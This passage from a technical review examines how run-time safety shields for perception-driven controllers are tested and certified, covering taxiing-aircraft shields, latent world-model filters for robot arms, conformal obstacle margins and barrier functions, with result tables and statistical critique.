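where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old shields on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen before the pair runs. If r is 1 for a run without a failure and ξ is 0.5, a pair in which only the old shield fails multiplies the score by 1.5, and a pair in which only the new shield fails halves it. Pairs that agree leave it unchanged. If the new shield is no better than the old one, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the evaluator can check after every pair and stop as soon as it does. Eight wins without a loss would be enough. Snyder and colleagues report savings of up to 70% compared with tests of a fixed size. They also found that graded scores separate policies faster than pass or fail, which suits shields well, since a stop can count as a result between the two.

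A single trained controller is only one sample of the training process, no matter how many times the evaluator runs it. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with several retrained controllers and calculate the uncertainty by treating each controller, rather than each run, as an independent repetition.

Finally, the paper should publish the counts for every threshold and every shield, including β = 0 (no shield). Readers could then apply a different penalty for stops, compare the shields at equal stuck rates, or notice a dip like the one at 0.90. Producing these counts requires little computation. At 83 milliseconds per decision, 1,000 TaxiNet runs with the envelope shield need less than half an hour of shield computation. Nine thresholds with five controllers would take about 21 hours on one processor core, and the server that Scarbro and Mangal used has 48 cores.

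## What does a mathematical guarantee add to test results?

A test measures how often one controller fails on one system. A safety theorem covers every controller behind the shield, even one built to cause a crash, but only if the theorem's assumptions hold. The work on imperfect perception contains three guarantees, each covering something different.

### Three guarantees

The horizon bound of Scarbro and colleagues covers a whole run under perfect perception. If λ is the highest look-ahead risk that the shield accepts for an action, assuming the best possible later actions, then for any controller

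P(failure within n steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The bound also assumes that the shield allows at least one action at the start and that the system never gets stuck. The second assumption matters because it can fail. The paper constructs a system in which an action the shield allows almost certainly leads to a stuck state.

The risk limits in the experiments (30%, 20% and 10%) guarantee only a 0.08%, 1.2% and 12% chance of surviving twenty steps. A longer look-ahead doesn't improve the bound. Suppose a safe state offers one harmless action and one that fails with probability λ, the risk limit. The shield always allows the risky action, because the harmless one will still be available afterwards. A controller that picks the risky action every time survives n steps with probability exactly (1 − λ)ⁿ, so no theorem with the same assumptions could give a better bound.

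Conformal coverage guarantees that, for a single camera image, the prediction set contains the true state with probability at least κ. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new image would be equally probable in any order. The guarantee doesn't account for actions, failures or the length of a run.

The 2026 guarantee of Scarbro and Mangal covers whole runs of the envelope shield under imperfect perception, and it has two levels of probability:

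P over the training data [ P(the system stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ] ≥ 1 − ε

Here C is the safe set, β is the shield's threshold, and γ is the lowest chance that an action allowed by the perfect-perception shield keeps the system in C for one more step. The total permitted error of the intervals for the reading probabilities is ε. (The paper writes λ for 1 − ε, which has nothing to do with the risk limit above.)

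The outer probability concerns the labelled images, which the engineer collects once. With probability at least 1 − ε, the intervals computed from these images contain every true reading rate. If they do, the envelope contains the true belief, so an allowed action has at least a β chance of being safe in the true state. A safe action then keeps the system in C with probability at least γ. Multiplying over H steps gives a probability of at least (βγ)ᴴ that the system stays in C throughout. If the images happen to be unrepresentative, the shield has no guarantee, and the engineer has no direct way to find out.

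The proof also needs a condition that the theorem doesn't list. At each step, the proof covers only runs that have stayed in C so far, but the shield's score averages over all runs with the same history. If a system can leave C and come back, an action could score 0.9 because it is safe for runs that left and returned, even though it is unsafe for those that stayed. The proof works if runs that leave C never return. This is true on the 2026 taxiway, where all fifteen non-failure states can belong to C and failure ends the run.

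### Coverage along a run

A shield needs the prediction set to contain the true state at every step, but coverage of each image separately gives only a weak guarantee of this. If each of twenty sets misses the true state with probability 5%, the guaranteed probability that all twenty contain it is zero, because the misses could fall in different runs, so that every run has one. If each set contains the true state with probability κ = 0.995, the guaranteed probability is 90%.

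Exchangeability is also doubtful once the shield is running. In their formal description, Scarbro and colleagues draw the first calibration set from an unshielded system that chooses actions at random, but in the experiment they drew it from random positions on the taxiway. Neither method reproduces the positions of a shielded aircraft that starts on the centreline. They leave to future work a guarantee that each allowed action is probably low-risk and a guarantee that covers a whole run.

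The later head-to-head test by Scarbro and Mangal can be used to check coverage along shielded runs. In that test, an action allowed in the true state never causes a failure, so every failed run must contain at least one prediction set that missed the true state. The readings are independent draws, so if coverage were 95% in every state, at most 64% of twenty-step runs would be expected to contain a miss. But 75% of the runs at κ = 0.95 failed, with an interval of 68% to 81%, so coverage must have been below 95% in at least some of the visited states.

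This doesn't contradict the conformal theorem, whose guarantee is only an average over images like those used for calibration. The controller may have visited states that the network recognises badly. The random perception tables also changed how often each label occurred. A third possible cause is that the network predicts position and heading separately. If κ applies to each output, the chance that both sets contain the true values could be as low as 90%.

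### Certified and observed safety

For the four systems in the 2026 tests γ is 1, so the certified probability of staying safe is simply βᴴ. Scarbro and Mangal compare it with the share of envelope-shield runs that didn't fail. The last column below adds the share that finished safely:

| System and threshold | Certified | Did not fail, random tables | Did not fail, adversarial table | Finished safely, random tables |
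|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% | 65.0% | 44.5% |
| TaxiNet, 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| TaxiNet, 0.95 | 35.8% | 66.0% | 73.0% | 39.5% |
| Obstacle, 0.85 | 1.7% | 87.5% | 81.5% | about 22% |
| Obstacle, 0.90 | 7.2% | 88.0% | 89.5% | about 17% |
| Obstacle, 0.95 | 27.7% | 94.5% | 92.5% | 14.0% |

The certificate is a lower limit, so an observed rate of 74.5% is consistent with a certified 12.2%. The gap arises partly because the formula assumes the lowest permitted score at every step, while an aircraft near the centreline usually has actions that score much higher than the threshold. The certificate also has to cover the worst possible controller, and the test used one trained to survive.

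Stuck runs widen the gap further. The theorem assumes that the controller always has an allowed action, but the comparison counts a stuck run as one that didn't fail. On Obstacle at β = 0.95, only 14% of runs finished safely, about half the certified 27.7%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that runs will finish. The theorem applies to a stuck run only if the fallback action keeps the system in C.

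Certifying a useful level of safety takes a very high threshold. To certify a 99% chance of safety over twenty steps, β would have to be 0.99^(1/20), or about 0.9995. The existing data could rarely support such a score from one reading. With 740 images of a state, about the average for TaxiNet, a misreading that never occurred could still have a true rate of up to 0.5%, ten times the 0.05% chance of error that the threshold would allow. The certified probability of safety also falls as runs get longer, and at β = 0.95 it is below 1% after 90 steps.

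A higher certified probability doesn't mean better observed safety either. On TaxiNet with random tables, raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 nearly triples the certified probability, but the share of test runs without a failure drops from 74.5% to 66%.

### Why good results don't confirm the assumptions

If the observed rate were reliably below the certificate, something would be wrong with the assumptions, the proof or the software. But a low certificate is very hard to contradict. At β = 0.90 on TaxiNet, about 184 of the 200 runs would have to fail to give clear evidence against it.

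Shields without this guarantee pass the same check. The current-reading shield at β = 0.85 avoided failure in 36% of its TaxiNet runs, far above the 3.9% that the formula gives for that threshold. The single-belief shield at β = 0.90 reached 64%, compared with 12.2%. (The single-belief shield would have the same guarantee if its point estimates were exactly right, since an interval can shrink to a single number. In these tests they generally aren't.)

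The simulation also makes most of the assumptions true by design, because its motion and its perception errors stay within the shield's model. So the outer probability in the theorem, the chance that the data produce good intervals, does not affect the results. An evaluator could test it by choosing one table as the truth, drawing artificial labelled images from it, and building a shield from them. Repeating this many times would show how often the intervals contain the whole table, and how much worse the shield performs when they don't.

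### Is the 5% error level per entry or in total?

The outer probability depends on the sum of the errors permitted for each interval. Scarbro and Mangal define one error level for each table entry and another for the total, but report using intervals "at significance level α=0.05" without stating which level they mean. The wording better fits the level for each entry.

The difference is large, because TaxiNet's table has 256 entries:

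| | 5% in total | 5% for each entry |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted error per entry | 0.02% | 5% |
| Sum over the table | 5% | 1,280% |
| Guaranteed confidence that all intervals are right | 95% | none |

If the 5% applies to each entry, up to about 13 intervals could miss their true rates on average. Even if the misses are assumed to be independent, as the paper suggests where that is defensible, the theorem would guarantee a confidence of only two in a million. The actual confidence may be much higher because these intervals are designed to be conservative, but the theorem wouldn't establish that.

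If the 5% applies to each entry, the engineer would have to lower each entry's error level to 0.02% to obtain the advertised kind of guarantee. For error rates of moderate size, this makes the intervals about 1.9 times as wide. The envelope shield would become stricter and probably get stuck more often than it did in the tests, so the published failure and stuck rates would describe a different shield from the one with 95% confidence. If the 5% is a total across all entries, the tested shield already has the guarantee.

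The experiment that varied α from 0.01 to 0.30 has the same ambiguity. These values give confidence levels from 99% down to 70% if α is the total across all entries, but they give no guarantee if α applies to each entry, because even 1% per entry adds up to 256%. A reader could check which meaning was used in the paper's archived code.

The outer probability has no clear meaning on Obstacle, because the intervals come from a noise level that the researchers chose and don't depend on a random sample of training data. The certificate for Obstacle assumes that these intervals are correct.

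### Errors in the motion model

The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities are exact. It accounts for random motion through γ, but the engineer must know how large the randomness is. Even a small error matters because it compounds at every step. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and twenty steps, the certified probability is 36%. It drops to 29% if γ is really 0.99, and to 4% if γ is 0.9, as in the 2025 study.

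Dividing a continuous machine into states introduces the same kind of error. Scarbro and Mangal suggest subtracting a bound on this error from γ, but they don't do so for any of their systems. The horizon bound, too, requires the shield's model to match the machine, even when the camera is perfect.

The five-step look-ahead in the 2025 study shows how a guarantee can depend on the way the code counts steps. If the five steps are five movements, an aircraft at the edge and pointing outwards has no allowed command at the 10% risk limit. Steering errors can take the aircraft from the centreline to that state, so the horizon bound wouldn't apply at that limit. But the published model of Scarbro and colleagues splits each control step into five stages: reading the position, reading the heading, choosing a command, applying actuator error and moving. If the five steps are these stages, the look-ahead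 covers only one movement, and every state has an allowed command.

### How loose is the envelope?

The theorem still holds if the envelope is too large, but the certificate is lower than it needs to be. Scarbro and Mangal measured that the envelope understated an action's worst score by 0.048 on average, compared with sampled beliefs. The average gap at each time step was mostly between 0.05 and 0.15.

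Suppose an action barely passes at β = 0.90, but its exact worst-case score is 0.948. Twenty such actions would have a 34% chance of all being safe, compared with the certified 12%. The average gap may not apply to actions near the threshold, so this example only indicates the possible size of the effect.

One improvement, which would take little extra computation, is for the envelope to track the numbers that the shield uses. The envelope now records only the highest and lowest probability of each state. It could also record, for each action, the lowest total probability of the states in which that action is allowed. The method already permits extra limits of this kind. On TaxiNet, which has three actions, this would add three linear programs to the 32 at each step.

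### Safety and freedom for the controller

Some unnecessary blocking would remain even with perfect perception and an exact calculation. In May 2026, Heck and colleagues examined two properties that classical shields combine. Strong safety means that every controller, once shielded, keeps its total probability of failure within a chosen limit. Strong permissiveness means that the shield never changes the behaviour of a controller that already meets the limit. A shield can have both if the limit is zero, but for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they found a five-state system in which no shield has both.

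In the example, the probability of failure may be at most 50%. A coin toss sends a robot to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A controller that chooses the fatal action only in the left room, or only in the right room, fails half the time, which is within the limit. A controller that chooses it in both rooms always fails.

Suppose the robot is in the left room and proposes the fatal action. The shield can't observe what the controller would have done in the right room. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, the third controller exceeds the limit, but if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a controller that was within the limit. Perfect perception is a special case of imperfect perception, so the result also rules out a general method for shields that work from readings.

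Heck and colleagues then looked for shields that keep strong safety while allowing as much as possible. They call such a shield saturated if it can't allow any further controller without breaking the limit. Their offline method approaches saturation by starting from a strict shield and going through a log of the controller's past choices, allowing each choice that keeps the worst-case total risk within the limit. An online version does the same between runs.

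They tested these methods on systems with perfect perception. In one, a delivery drone's controller ignored safety and failed 24% of the time without a shield. With a limit of 20%, the results were:

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, no avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed margin above the safest action's risk | 24.0% | 100% |
| Online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
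| Offline | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The fixed-margin shield checks each action separately, and here it let the total risk exceed the limit. The online and offline shields allow far more actions than the classical one because they account for earlier choices.

The envelope shield tracks past readings but not the risk it has already accepted, so it applies the same threshold at step 20 whether the first nineteen actions were nearly certain to be safe or barely passed. An alternative is to give each run a risk budget. When γ is 1, an action that scores 0.90 uses at most 10 percentage points of risk. If the shield keeps the total at or below 20 points on every run, the probability of failure is at most 20%, whatever the controller does. This budget would allow one action with a score of 0.90 and nineteen with scores of 0.995, while the present formula certifies only 12% safety for the same sequence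 at β = 0.90. Once the budget ran out, the shield would have to block every action that carried any risk, so some runs would still get stuck.

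## How are shields tested when they work directly from camera images?

Every shield described so far needs a list of states. Sixteen states are enough for the taxiing aircraft, but nobody can write such a list for a robot arm that melts wax or picks up an open bag of sweets. For these tasks, researchers instead run the shield on a description of the scene that a neural network learns to produce from camera images.

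In a network called a latent world model, an encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A separate classifier, trained on labelled images, judges whether a latent state is safe. A latent safety filter is a shield that uses these parts to predict where a proposed action will lead, and switches to a fallback action if the prediction looks dangerous.

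Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, tested the prediction step alone. From recent images of a simulated racing car, their networks estimated whether the car would still be on the track some steps later. Over long horizons, the networks produced well-calibrated probabilities more easily than correct yes-or-no predictions.

The numbers in a latent state have no assigned meanings, so an engineer can't check whether they include a quantity such as temperature. If the latent state leaves a quantity out, the filter can't track uncertainty about it. In the taxiway example, the belief always includes the heading, even when its value is uncertain.

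### Wax that overheats and rice that spills

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, built two robot tasks in which a colour camera misses something important.

In the first experiment, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let the wax exceed 72°C. The arm carries a colour camera and an infrared camera. Kim and colleagues trained one filter on colour images only and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings of an operator lifting the pan. The infrared images supplied the safety labels for both filters. In the test, the controller left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. The filter trained on both kinds of image lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

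A trial ended when the arm lifted the pan safely or when the learned classifier detected overheating. The 85% figure is therefore based on failures to lift the pan, which may differ slightly from how often the wax passed 72°C.

A simulated version of the task makes the cause easier to see. A vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but the colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. The colour-only filter learned to keep the vehicle in the zone, where it overheated without any image showing it. An evaluator who counted failures from those images would have found none. To detect these failures, the evaluator needs labels from an instrument that the filter doesn't have.

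In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. A spill means more than five grains have visibly left the bottle. The colour camera shows a spill once it happens, but it doesn't show whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger helps determine that. Kim and colleagues trained the world models on 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle.

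The world model predicted the probability of a spill for each planned sequence of 16 movements. The researchers first let the arm carry out every plan so they could compare the predictions with what happened. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave more than half of the spill-causing sequences a spill probability below 20%, while the model with touch did so once.

Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the filter can't detect whether the system is unsafe now. The rice problem is a prediction gap, because the filter can detect a failure but can't predict it.

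### Why 87% accuracy hid the problem

Before running the robot, an evaluator can check how much the encoded images reveal about safety. Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the safety label from the encoder's output. On colour images of the wax, the probe was right 87% of the time, which seems accurate enough to build a filter on.

Most of the images were probably safe, though, since about 10% of the wax sequences in a related test in the same paper were unsafe. If the same share applies here, labelling every image "safe" would be right 90% of the time, more often than the probe. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe images and on unsafe ones, was only 62.6%. Combined with its overall accuracy and the assumed 10% share, this implies that it correctly classified about 93% of the safe images but only 32% of the overheated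 ones.

Mutual information doesn't reward a classifier for guessing the common answer. It measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before looking at the image. If a share p of the images is unsafe, it is

H(Y) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

For p = 10%, this gives 0.469 bits. H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, is hard to calculate for images. Kim and colleagues replace it with the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Cross-entropy can't be smaller than H(Y | X), so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Dividing this bound by H(Y) puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

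Consider a probe that ignores the image and always reports a 10% chance of danger. Its cross-entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, the same as H(Y), so it scores zero despite its 90% accuracy. These are the measured results:

| Task and sensor | Share of possible information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 22.1% | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, infrared | 80.1% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
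| Wax, both | 85.3% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, colour | 96.2% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch | 22.1% | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 96.8% | 99.5% | 98.8% |

For wax, the measure separates the two cameras much more clearly than accuracy does. For rice, an engineer relying on it would choose the wrong sensor. Colour scores 96% and touch 22%, even though touch made the predictions reliable. The gap arises because the label records whether rice has already spilled. A label for whether a spill follows within the next 16 steps would fit the purpose better.

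To look for prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues gave each world model three images and compared its predictions for the next 16 steps with what happened in recordings it had not seen. This check almost missed the rice problem. The colour-only model was right 98.2% of the time and the model with touch 98.5%, and each missed about 6% of the unsafe cases. The difference was clear only in cases where the two models disagreed, and the model with touch was right in 75% of those. Many of the recorded cases may have been easy, for example because the rice was already falling. The robot trials focused on the movements that led to a spill, and the colour-only model did badly in them.

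### What the remedies gained and cost

Adding sensors to the robot would solve both problems, but Kim and colleagues also looked for solutions that need only a colour camera while the robot is operating.

For the wax, a third world model receives colour images and learns to reconstruct the matching infrared images as well, so the infrared camera is needed only during training. The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Its encoder still captured only 15% of the possible information about the current safety label, so the training had not made the temperature visible. The training instead improved the model's predictions of how actions affect safety, for example that lifting the pan cools the wax.

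The new filter therefore learned to lift the pan but not when to lift it. It stepped in at about 67°C on average, with a standard deviation of 4°C, compared with about 71°C and 1.5°C for the filter with both cameras. These temperatures assume that infrared brightness rises evenly with temperature, as the camera's range and the 72°C threshold suggest. A filter that lifted the pan immediately would also have scored 20 out of 20, so the lift rate should be reported with the intervention temperature.

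For the rice, they left the world models unchanged and adjusted the threshold at which the filter blocks a movement. They used conformal prediction, the calibration method behind the conformal shield, to limit the share of spill-causing movements that the filter accepts to 12%. With 50 recorded spills, the method sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest spill probability that the model had predicted for them. This came to 0.24 with touch and only 0.02 with colour alone. Each filter then faced 50 full and 50 empty bottles:

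| Filter | Full bottle: arm pours | Empty bottle: arm pours |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the 12% target, but the colour-only filter did so by blocking nearly everything, including 82% of the harmless movements. Blocking 86% of all movements at random would have produced 14% in both columns, and with 50 trials per entry, the difference between 14% and 18% could easily be chance. Calibration made this filter block more movements but did not improve its ability to distinguish full bottles from empty ones.

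### Counting what a representation cannot separate

A filter can tell situations apart only if their latent states differ. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use this to define a measure called the overlap, which an evaluator can calculate from recorded actions, each labelled safe or dangerous by its outcome. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall into the same cell as a dangerous one. The paper reports it alongside the missed-danger and needless-block rates, which it calls the miss rate and the refusal rate.

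A cell is a group of similar latent states combined with similar actions. Grouping is necessary because two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent state. Here is a small example with 20 safe and 5 dangerous actions in four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 0 |

Cells B and C contain dangerous actions, so the overlap is (6 + 2) / 20 = 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every action in B and C, including 8 safe ones, to avoid accepting any dangerous action. If it may accept one dangerous action in five, it can allow B, and its refusal rate for safe actions falls from 40% to 10%.

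The general proof follows the same steps. Let cell j hold aⱼ safe and bⱼ dangerous actions. A filter with a miss rate of zero must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1. It therefore refuses at least as many safe actions as those cells contain. Dividing by the total number of safe actions gives

refusal rate ≥ (Σ aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (Σ aⱼ over all cells) = overlap

Refusing exactly those cells achieves this minimum, so no better bound is possible for this kind of filter.

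The bound doesn't apply to most filters in use, because a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells, and would be zero if every recorded action had its own cell. A single wrong label can also change the overlap. If the dangerous action in cell B were really safe, the overlap would drop from 40% to 2 in 21, or about 10%. The measure is useful for comparing encoders on the same data with equally fine cells.

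Mootz and colleagues made such a comparison in a simulated maze, where a ball has to reach a goal without touching a wall or a block. The ball's position and speed come from motion sensors, but the block appears only in the camera images. When a filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. They recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions, of which 17% were dangerous, and tested three designs:

- The first trains a safety classifier on the latent state of a finished world model.
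- The second adds the safety labels to the world model's own training.
- The third leaves the world model alone and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels.

All three filters were calibrated to accept 2% of dangerous actions. The first three columns of results come from recorded actions, and the last two come from running a planner in 150 new episodes. The goal column covers the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal.

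| Design | Overlap | Block-related dangers accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% | 4% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% | 7% |

The separate encoder halves needless refusals and lets the planner reach as many goals as it does without a filter. Episodes with this encoder end in contact slightly more often than episodes with the other filters, partly because the other filters stop the ball in more than 60% of episodes with a reachable goal.

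All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall, as intended, but this rate hid a serious defect in the first filter, which accepted 15.3% of the actions made dangerous by the block. To find out why, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter gave the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the separate encoder's filter was correct on both scenes in 86% of pairs. Paired scenes are an easy way to test any image-based shield, provided the evaluator can guess which quantity the shield may be missing.

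A separate encoder can recover information that the world model's encoder discarded, but only if the image contains it. It would not have helped with the wax, because the colour image doesn't show temperature. The refusal rate also depends on how good the classifier is. Given the ball's true state and the block's true position, the same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder.

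*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in a filter that lets a user specify a danger with a picture. The filter compares the current latent state with the picture's. On a simulated car, the world model's original latent states gave a balanced accuracy of 75.5%, and adding a small network trained to measure similarity by position raised it to 94.2%.

### Calibrating the room instead of the picture

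Conformal methods can also work on a map of obstacles that an ordinary planner then uses. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a four-legged robot crossing a room full of chairs. A ready-made detector draws a box around each chair it finds, and the method enlarges every box by a safety margin.

A margin calibrated on average images can fail because the planner may take the robot to places where the detector works badly. The conformal shield on the taxiway has the same problem. Dixit and colleagues avoid it by treating a whole room as one example. For each of 400 simulated rooms, they found the smallest margin that would cover every visible chair from each of 2,000 sampled positions. They then chose a margin large enough for a new room with 85% probability. Because each room's margin covers its worst sampled position, changing the route doesn't invalidate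 the guarantee, as long as the sampled positions represent the room well.

The margin for the physical robot was 73 centimetres, compared with 2 centimetres for a method that averaged over positions. To keep the large boxes from blocking the robot's path, the planner treats a spot as occupied only if every box estimate so far has included it, and the boxes shrink as the robot sees more.

In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions with the room-based margin. With the averaging method it collided in 14% of them, and changing one planner setting reduced this to 2% without any change to the detector's calibration. In 30 real rooms, the robot avoided collisions in 27 trials with the room-based margin and 15 with the averaging method. The abstract's "up to 40%" improvement in safety matches this difference of 40 percentage points. The study did not test a hand-picked margin, such as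 50 centimetres, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from calibration rather than from having a large margin. The method assumes that the obstacles don't move.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception*, use a network that gives every pixel of a satellite image a probability of being hazardous. They calibrate the cut-off for marking a pixel as hazardous so that the expected share of missed hazard pixels stays below a chosen limit. An agent learning to cross the terrain then receives a penalty for entering the marked area. Nothing blocks its actions, so this is a safer way to train a controller rather than a run-time shield.

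The best version found 69% of hazardous pixels in images of lunar craters, up from 10% without calibration. Its precision, the share of marked pixels that were really hazardous, fell from 45% to 26%. On images of water, it found 99.7% of hazardous pixels, up from 94.8%, and precision fell from 96% to 73%. The abstract's phrase "near-complete detection" fits the water results but not the crater results.

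Calibration had a smaller effect on navigation than on the map. In one crater environment, agents with the uncalibrated map spent about a third of their training time in hazards, compared with about a fifth for agents with one of the calibrated maps. The average distance to the nearest crater rose from about 6 pixels to 8. Bethell and colleagues also report robustness to distribution shift, but their test added noise to the distances the agent receives. The images stayed the same, so the test did not measure how well the calibration works on unfamiliar terrain.

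### Barrier functions and measurement error

Control engineers have another way to handle imperfect measurements. A control barrier function B gives each state a number that is positive in the safe region and falls to zero at its edge. At each step, the filter picks the action closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies

B(next state) ≥ α · B(current state)

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, B is its distance from the wall in metres, and α is 0.8. The robot may then use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. At 2 metres, it may move 0.4 metres closer.

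In 2020, Dean and co-authors extended this idea to learned perception with measurement-robust barrier functions. Their method requires each action to be safe in every state that the measurement error allows. If the robot estimates that the wall is 2 metres away but could be wrong by 0.5 metres, the wall may be only 1.5 metres away, and the largest permitted step shrinks to 0.3 metres.

This protection depends on a trustworthy error limit. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) assumes such a limit is known, for example from the estimator's properties. A distance sensor may have a known limit, but a neural network that overlooks an obstacle can be wrong by any amount. Tests should therefore include errors beyond the assumed limit.

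*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) instead builds a safety reserve into the barrier condition and proves that the filter can then treat a slightly wrong estimate as the true state. Larger reserves give stronger guarantees in theory, but very large ones make the commands jump when the estimate changes even slightly. Noisy readings cause such changes, so an evaluator should measure how smooth the commands are as well as how often the machine fails.

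When errors are random, the shield's designer has to choose a formula for handling them. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) compares formulas that respond differently to uncertainty. One makes the robot more cautious about an uncertain position when it is close to an obstacle. Another responds to uncertainty equally at any distance, and can leave the robot fairly aggressive when the sensors are noisy and the position estimate is very uncertain. A test far from any obstacle could miss this difference.

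Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, combined barrier functions with latent world models. A robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them, using camera images and the position of its gripper. They compared a filter that switches completely to a fallback action with a barrier filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible. Each method had 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

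| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter replaced every spill with a stall, so the success rate stayed the same. Counting only spills would have ranked the two filters equally. The barrier filter worked only after the researchers trained the safety classifier so that its output changed gradually between safe and unsafe. With an ordinary classifier, whose output jumps at the boundary, the barrier filter stalled as often as the switching filter. Because the camera can see spills, this experiment tests how well a filter intervenes but not how it handles missing information.

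### What robot trials add, and what their numbers leave open

Whoever writes a small model chooses in advance which quantities it contains. A simulated wax task with a list of states would have included temperature, and a shield could have tracked a belief about it. The robot trials revealed a filter whose internal representation did not reliably include temperature. Real images also introduce their own errors, some of which persist across images, so the evaluator does not have to specify error rates or assume that errors are independent.

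Trials on a robot can also reveal how a filter disturbs the controller. From one starting position, the barrier filter prevented all spills of sweets but completed only 40% of the lifts. Nakamura and colleagues found that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions the controller had not encountered in training and couldn't continue from. A shield test that replaces blocked actions inside a sixteen-state model can produce this effect only if the controller's training left out some of the states.

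The drawback is the small number of trials. The intervals for wax and rice below come from Kim and colleagues, and the others are Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Robot trial | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour only: pan lifted | 3 of 20 | 4–39% |
| Wax, infrared added: pan lifted | 20 of 20 | 80–100% |
| Rice, empty bottle, colour only: arm pours | 9 of 50 | 9–32% |
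| Rice, empty bottle, touch added: arm pours | 30 of 50 | 45–73% |
| Chairs, room-based margin: no collision | 27 of 30 | 74–97% |
| Chairs, averaging method: no collision | 15 of 30 | 33–67% |
| Sweets, barrier filter, two risky starts: spilled | 0 of 40 | 0–9% |

The differences in the main comparisons are large enough that even 20 trials support them. The trials are much weaker evidence about absolute safety rates. Dixit and colleagues conclude that their 85% guarantee holds on the real robot, but a robot with a true rate of 80% would still avoid collisions in at least 27 of 30 rooms about 12% of the time. In the trials with sweets, the third starting position gives no evidence that the filter prevents spills, because the unfiltered controller never spilled from there.

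The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Kim and colleagues saved each wax filter's policy 15 times during training and reported only the best version. The colour-only filter's failure is more convincing as a result, since even its best version left the pan on the hotplate in 17 trials. But the other two filters' perfect scores are less convincing, because retraining one of them might produce a worse version.
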